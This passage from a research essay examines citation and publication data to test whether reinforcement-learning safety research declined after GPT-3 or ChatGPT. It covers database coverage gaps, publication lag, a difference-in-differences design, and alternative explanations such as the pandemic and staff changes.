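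*Constrained Policy Optimization* would make a helpful comparison. Language-model researchers have some reason to cite it, since methods such as Safe RLHF borrow from constrained RL, but they have far more reason to cite work on human preferences. If papers about RL agents cited it as often as before but cited Christiano and colleagues less, the likeliest explanation would be a change within reward learning, and the case for a general loss of interest in RL safety would be weaker.

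### Why databases give different answers

Citation databases agree fairly well about journals. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex had 2.4% fewer computer science papers from top-tier journals than Scopus. For 74% of the institutions, the two counts were within 10% of each other. But much machine learning research appears in preprints and conference proceedings, which are harder to index, and the five works show several of the difficulties.

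Google's research site lists *Concrete Problems* by Amodei and colleagues as a preprint, with no journal or conference. OpenAI hosts *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, the Safety Gym paper, as a PDF on its website. The paper doesn't appear in DBLP's list of works by Joshua Achiam, a co-author. The list's only entry for 2019 is on a different subject.

Scopus and Web of Science keep a reference as a secondary entry even when they don't index the cited work, but according to Borrego and Urbano, OpenAlex loses it. If OpenAlex had no record for the Safety Gym paper, it would count none of the paper's citations, however many researchers used the benchmark.

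Christiano and colleagues' paper has too many records. DBLP lists the conference version and the preprint separately, and the preprint has its own identifier. A database that fails to merge the two divides the citations between them. Borrego and Urbano found one *Nature* article with two records in OpenAlex, one showing 66,550 citations and the other 3,729, which differ by a factor of almost 18. The journal's own website gave 3,473.

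Splitting a paper's citations between two records can also produce a false trend. If RL researchers mostly cite the conference version and language-model researchers mostly cite the preprint, interest in the paper might appear to fade in the conference record alone and to surge in the preprint record alone. A citation series should combine both records and count each citing paper once.

### Missing reference lists and recent years

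A database can count a citation only if it has the reference list of the citing paper. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) found no references for 67% of the works in OpenAlex and suggested that most of them do have references that OpenAlex never received. By November 2025, Borrego and Urbano put the figure at 64%.

These percentages make the problem look worse than it is for recent research, since OpenAlex holds many old or minor items. Borrego and Urbano also cite a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications that appear in all three main databases. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these publications, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million, so OpenAlex had about 19% fewer than the other two.

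A 19% loss would change the shape of the curve only if the rate of loss varied from year to year. The same is true of recall in a keyword search.

Citation indexes probably cover the newest papers less completely. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share human researchers' taste in research, needed a large collection of recent AI papers. Every index it tried lagged on recent preprints, and a small share of the papers lacked a usable reference list. The missing citations would therefore fall mostly in the last year or two, when people already expect to see a decline.

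Ratul and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Semantic Scholar with the official programmes of four conferences. They searched for each conference and year, then counted the accepted papers missing from the results and the records that didn't belong, such as workshop papers and duplicates.

| Conference | Years checked | Accepted papers missing | Records that don't belong |
|---|---|---|---|
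| AAAI | 2010–2025 | 6,715 | 7,861 |
| ICLR | 2013–2025 | 6,343 | 6,677 |
| ICML | 2013–2025 | 5,890 | 2,662 |
| NeurIPS | 2000–2024 | 2,105 | 2,622 |
| Total | | 21,053 | 19,822 |

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Semantic Scholar's total is only 1,231 papers too low, so someone who checked just the totals might think the data were fine.

The missing papers make up 41% of the 14,281 ICML papers that Ratul and colleagues collected. They attribute the extreme gaps in 2024 and 2025 to slow indexing, but the errors were already growing with the conferences before then. Some of the missing papers may be in Semantic Scholar as preprints, in which case their citations still count. The errors therefore distort a breakdown of citations by conference more than a yearly count.

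OpenAlex's ready-made yearly citation counts cover only the last ten years and leave out any year with no citations, according to its documentation page *Work object*. A series for *Concrete Problems* will therefore lose its earliest years as time passes. Retrieving the citing works and sorting them by date avoids this. The retrieval date still needs recording because OpenAlex keeps adding sources, and counts downloaded a year apart may differ for that reason alone.

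### Counting from the papers themselves

It may be better to avoid citation databases. Ratul and colleagues extracted references directly from the PDFs on official conference sites and have released their code and citation data. Someone could use their method to find what fraction of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each year cite each of the five works. Citations of a preprint or a PDF on a company website would then count like any others, the denominator would be exact, and slow indexing would have no effect. The labels for substantive use could also separate papers that run experiments with Safety Gym from those that only mention it, although the labelling of NeurIPS 2025 was not yet complete.

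The collection has no robotics or control conferences, so anyone using this method would also need to extract references from the proceedings of a few. Otherwise, citations to *Constrained Policy Optimization* could appear to fall only because papers citing it had moved to those conferences.

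## Dating the change and testing the link to GPT-3

Paper counts and citations can't show by themselves why a subject declined, but their timing can rule out some causes. Attributing the decline in RL safety research to GPT-3 requires evidence that the decline came after GPT-3's release and that other events of the same years don't explain it equally well.

### Publication lag

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. By then, the deadlines for ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020 had passed, and the NeurIPS 2020 deadline was about a week away. Nearly every paper at those three conferences therefore describes research that began before GPT-3 was public. Even if the fall in technical safety papers between 2019 and 2020 in the TAI database were real, it would be weak evidence of GPT-3's effect.

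Suppose, for illustration, that a project takes six months from choosing a topic to submitting the paper. The deadline for ICLR 2021 was in early October 2020, so a typical paper there would have begun in April 2020, before GPT-3. The first conferences made up mostly of projects chosen after GPT-3 would be ICML and NeurIPS in 2021. The same calculation for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, gives ICLR 2024, with NeurIPS 2023 on the borderline. The number of RL safety papers should therefore have started to fall in 2021 if GPT-3 drove people out of the field, or around 2024 if ChatGPT did.

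Actual lags vary a lot, and many are longer. A doctoral student who chose safe exploration in 2018 might still be publishing on it in 2022 or 2023, because changing subject halfway through a degree is hard. A field can therefore keep producing papers for years after people have stopped joining it. Job advertisements, calls for grant proposals and the topics of new doctoral students would show a change in priorities sooner than publications do. For example, OpenAI was still inviting applications to work on safe exploration in November 2019.

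### When language models took over the conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban provide the clearest yearly series on the rise of language models. For the five conferences they studied, they counted the papers whose extracted keywords contain the phrase "language model". The shares below are those counts divided by their totals for all papers.

| Year | Papers with a language-model keyword | All papers | Share |
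|---|---|---|---|
| Each year to 2022 | Under 340 | 8,733 in 2022 | Under 4% in 2022 |
| 2023 | 944 | 12,121 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 3,720 | 19,800 | 18.8% |

If GPT-3 had quickly changed what most conference authors worked on, the count should have jumped in 2021 or 2022. It stayed below 340 in both years, then at least doubled in 2023 and roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The change in publishing therefore came after ChatGPT. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, reports similar timing. The share of papers about these models grew substantially from early 2023, and by late 2024 they made up 75% of papers at ACL and over 30% of the arXiv papers in the survey's collection. Silva dates the sharpest rise in safety papers to between 2023 and 2024.

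However, this kind of count registers a keyword only if it is prominent in a paper, and counting any mention gives a different date. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) searched the full text of 7,650 papers from ten language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2023. The share of papers that mentioned language models at least once was 35% at ACL 2020, rose by about five percentage points per conference, and reached 84% at EMNLP in late 2023. At ACL 2022 alone, 407 papers mentioned them, more than Khanbayov and Kurban found by keyword that year across all five of their conferences.

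The full-text series has no obvious break at GPT-3. One of its two largest jumps, from 35% to 45%, came between ACL 2020 and EMNLP 2020, but the EMNLP submission deadline fell within about a week of GPT-3's appearance. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its derivatives accounted for 55% of all mentions of specific models at EMNLP 2020, compared with 5% for the whole GPT family. By EMNLP 2023 the GPT family accounted for 30%, and most of those mentions were of GPT-3 models.

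Zhu and Rzeszotarski also measured how often papers used the term. Until the end of 2021, the average number of mentions per paper grew about as fast as the share of papers that mentioned it. From 2022 the average grew much faster, and by EMNLP 2023 it was 168% higher than if it had only kept pace with the share. Language models were therefore spreading steadily as a topic before GPT-3, received more intense attention in 2022, and dominated titles and keywords from 2023.

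None of these series tracks the people who worked on RL safety. Under Silva's narrow definition, only 34 of the almost 7,000 papers that eight conferences accepted in 2020 were safety papers. If half the researchers who wrote them had switched to language models as soon as GPT-3 came out, the change would have been too small to see in a count of all accepted papers. The keyword series is good evidence about machine learning in general, but not about the small community that Byrnes says forgot about RL agents.

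### Comparing RL safety with the rest of RL

A better test would compare RL safety research with other RL research, because the two appear at the same conferences, need the same skills and were affected by the same pandemic. The estimate would be the change in RL safety research minus the change in other RL research over the same years, a design economists call difference-in-differences.

Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the numbers of RL safety papers before and after GPT-3, and *R*₀ and *R*₁ the numbers of other RL papers. Then

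*D* = (ln *S*₁ − ln *S*₀) − (ln *R*₁ − ln *R*₀).

The logarithms make this a comparison of growth rates, which matters because the two groups differ so much in size. The figures below are invented.

| Papers (invented) | 2019 | 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL safety | 40 | 60 | 1.5-fold |
| Other RL | 400 | 800 | 2-fold |

Here *D* = ln 1.5 − ln 2 = −0.29. Converting back from logarithms gives 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, so RL safety ended with 25% fewer papers than the 80 it would have had if it had kept pace. Subtracting the raw changes instead would give 20 − 400 = −380, a loss much larger than the total number of papers on the subject.

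The estimate rests on the assumption that RL safety and other RL would have grown at the same rate if GPT-3 had never appeared. Growth rates before 2020 offer an indirect check. If the two were already growing at different rates, the assumption is doubtful. They may well have been, since RL safety was tiny when *Concrete Problems* appeared in 2016 and probably grew faster than the rest of RL for a few years. That kind of growth slows down even without language models, and *D* would wrongly include the slowdown in its estimate of GPT-3's negative effect.

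The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the event being tested. GPT-3 may have drawn people out of RL in general. If so, both groups lost papers and *D* understates the effect. Later, RL became a standard way to train language models, which increased the count of "other RL" papers and would make RL safety appear to fall behind. Anyone running the test should do it both with and without language-model papers in the two groups, to see how much the result changes.

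Small counts also make the ratio uncertain. If the invented counts are subject to ordinary chance variation, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.75 runs from about 0.49 to 1.14, so the apparent loss could be due to chance. Pooling three years on each side, with the same yearly averages, narrows the interval to about 0.59 to 0.95, which is precise enough to detect a loss but not to tell whether it was small or large.

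Even a precise *D* wouldn't show that GPT-3 was the cause, because anything that affected RL safety but not other RL after 2019 would produce the same number. Calculating *D* separately for each year relative to 2019 would help. If *D* first moved away from zero in 2021, the timing would fit GPT-3, while a first move in 2024 would fit ChatGPT and a decline already under way in 2018 would fit neither.

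### Other things that happened at the same time

The pandemic is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from GPT-3 by date, since laboratories closed about two months before GPT-3 appeared. The pandemic should have hurt research on physical robots much more than research on simulated ones, and the effect should have faded by about 2022. GPT-3 gave researchers no particular reason to drop physical robots before simulated ones. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the combined number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew by 36% in 2020, 19% in 2021 and 15% in 2022, then by 33% in 2023. This temporary slowdown is compatible with disrupted research, but it affected all topics together and can't explain why RL safety in particular would suffer.

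Companies also became more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. If secrecy reduced the number of RL safety papers, those with company authors should have fallen while those from universities held up, and the same companies should also have published fewer papers on other subjects. The timing would fit a decline that began in 2023, but not one that began in 2021.

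Staff changes could matter a great deal in a field this small. The Safety Gym paper had three authors, all at OpenAI. One of them, Dario Amodei, left and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and another, Alex Ray, worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI also said in 2021 that it had disbanded its robotics team. Such events would cause a sudden drop at one organisation, with the same people appearing on different papers elsewhere. The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 is less relevant because that team mostly studied language models, so losing it would reduce a count of language-model safety papers. DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023 came too late to explain a decline starting in 2021.

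GPT-3, or the work that led to it, may have caused moves of this kind. If so, adjusting for them as if they were independent would remove part of the effect the test is meant to detect.

Funders' priorities should be visible in the acknowledgements of papers. If donors worried about advanced AI had lost interest in RL agents, papers thanking those donors would have declined, while papers thanking engineering agencies would not. The FTX Future Fund, a large new source of money for AI safety, collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate by date. But a general shortage of money is hard to reconcile with the steep growth in safety papers afterwards. For funding to explain the decline in RL work, funders would have had to redirect their support from RL agents to language models, and no one has tallied acknowledgements to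 check whether they did.

Another explanation for the change is commercial influence, which predates GPT-3. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stagnated. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research, had more influence, and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The paper came out in January 2022, so the pattern began before GPT-3 could have had much effect on the literature. On this account, GPT-3 was a product of a trend that was already narrowing the field.

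Klinger and colleagues also describe an economic model in which researchers have strong incentives to contribute to the dominant technology, even when everyone would benefit from continued work on an alternative. This helps explain why people would stop working on RL agents once language models were ahead, but it doesn't predict which technology will get ahead. In the mid-2010s, large companies were putting money and computers into game-playing agents, so the same incentives would have drawn researchers to deep RL.

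### Following the researchers

If GPT-3 caused the fall in RL safety publications, it would have done so by leading researchers to change topic, so the two explanations are largely compatible. The most direct test would be to track what everyone who published on RL safety before 2020 published next. The list of researchers is probably not hard to compile, but no published study appears to have run this test.

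The closest model is a study of a different field. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) asked whether language-processing researchers had started sending their papers to general machine-learning conferences. Jurgens selected 4,181 people who had published at least three papers on language processing between 2015 and 2020, devoted at least half of their output to the subject, and published on it again between 2021 and 2026. On average, the share of their papers at specialist language venues stayed near 80% until 2020 and fell to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine-learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%.

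Comparing each author with their own past work keeps an influx of new authors from being mistaken for a change in behaviour. Two features of the design need to change before it is used for RL safety. First, Jurgens dropped 1,222 of 5,403 candidates (23%) because they had no paper on language processing after 2020. That filter is sensible for studying where active researchers publish, but in a study of whether people abandoned RL safety, an equivalent filter would exclude everyone who had.

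The other feature is the dividing line, which Jurgens places between 2020 and 2022. The shift was statistically significant wherever the line fell from 2017 to 2022, including years before GPT-3 existed. A before-and-after comparison can be significant at every date as long as behaviour changed at some point, so significance doesn't date the change. For RL safety, recording the years of each person's last paper on RL agents and first paper on language models would be more informative. GPT-3 is a plausible cause if the first language-model papers cluster in 2021, but ChatGPT is a more plausible one if they cluster in 2023 and 2024.

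Some of these people would have left RL safety even without GPT-3. *Mapping Research Trajectories* (2022), a study of machine-learning authors, observed that many change focus early in their careers, and that those who change a lot often follow whatever is popular. The study describes this observation as anecdotal and does not measure how common the pattern is. Still, many of the people writing about RL safety in 2018 were students, and so early in their careers. If, for example, 40% of them had left the subject by 2023, and 35% of comparable authors had left some other part of RL, very few of the departures could be attributed to GPT-3.

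There is some evidence that scientists have been changing topic more since ChatGPT. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) scores how far authors pivot from their earlier subjects. Among authors at an advanced career stage, the score rose about 15%, from 0.223 in 2022 to 0.256 in 2025, while among junior authors it stayed fairly stable. The study covers many sciences, and part of the rise could come from people using language models to enter unfamiliar subjects. It makes a general increase in topic changes after 2022 more believable, but it is not evidence about what RL safety researchers did in 2020.

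Tracking established authors also misses people who never entered the field, which can shrink even if all its veterans stay, because students choose other topics. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 16,979 papers and found that half of all first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science outside language processing. Some may have come from RL. Others may be people who would have started a doctorate on safe exploration five years earlier, and they would not appear in a list of former RL safety authors.

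### The case for GPT-3 as the turning point

The people whose priorities are in dispute are a small, well-informed group that reacts quickly to new systems. *Diary of a Doomer* dates the surge in safety research on current systems to 2020, and the RL safety veterans who worked on InstructGPT must have started that work well before ChatGPT. Silva's count of safety papers also rose early, from 34 in 2020 to an average of 63 a year in 2021 and 2022, while the number of accepted papers grew by only about a fifth.

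On this view, the late jump in the keyword series reflects GPT-3's influence after a typical delay. Khanbayov and Kurban studied five past surges and found a gap of one to three years, about two on average, between a topic's first appearance at scale and its surge across several conferences. Two or three years after GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020 is 2022 or 2023. ChatGPT was itself descended from GPT-3, so attributing the jump to ChatGPT alone would be a little arbitrary.

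The two-year gap is weaker support than it looks because language models are one of the five topics it comes from, which makes the argument partly circular. The gap also starts when a topic already appears in a fair number of papers, not when it is invented.

### The case against

Some of the most prominent researchers moved to language models before GPT-3 existed, and then helped build it. Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei, its last, had both worked with Christiano and Leike on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences. In 2019 Brown, Amodei and Christiano co-wrote a paper applying the same method to GPT-2. For them, GPT-3 was a result of the move. It could still have persuaded others to follow, but the move had begun by 2019 at the latest, so something earlier must have caused it, such as the success of GPT-2 or the hope that larger models would keep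 improving.

The partial counts also rose when a loss of interest caused by GPT-3 should have reduced them. Of the 47 papers on hard safety guarantees that Krasowski and colleagues collected, 5 are from 2021 and 17 from 2022. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose search ran to late 2023, report increasing growth in safety publications from 2016 and attribute part of it to the spread of deep learning. Neither count isolates people worried about advanced AI, and engineers had less reason to care about GPT-3. But the claim that GPT-3 caused RL safety publications to fall requires a fall in 2021 or 2022, and the existing data don't reliably show one.

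The case against GPT-3 as the cause of the change in publications is clearly stronger than the case for it. Whether GPT-3 changed the priorities of a few dozen researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley is still an open question, which the dates of their first papers on language models would do much to settle.
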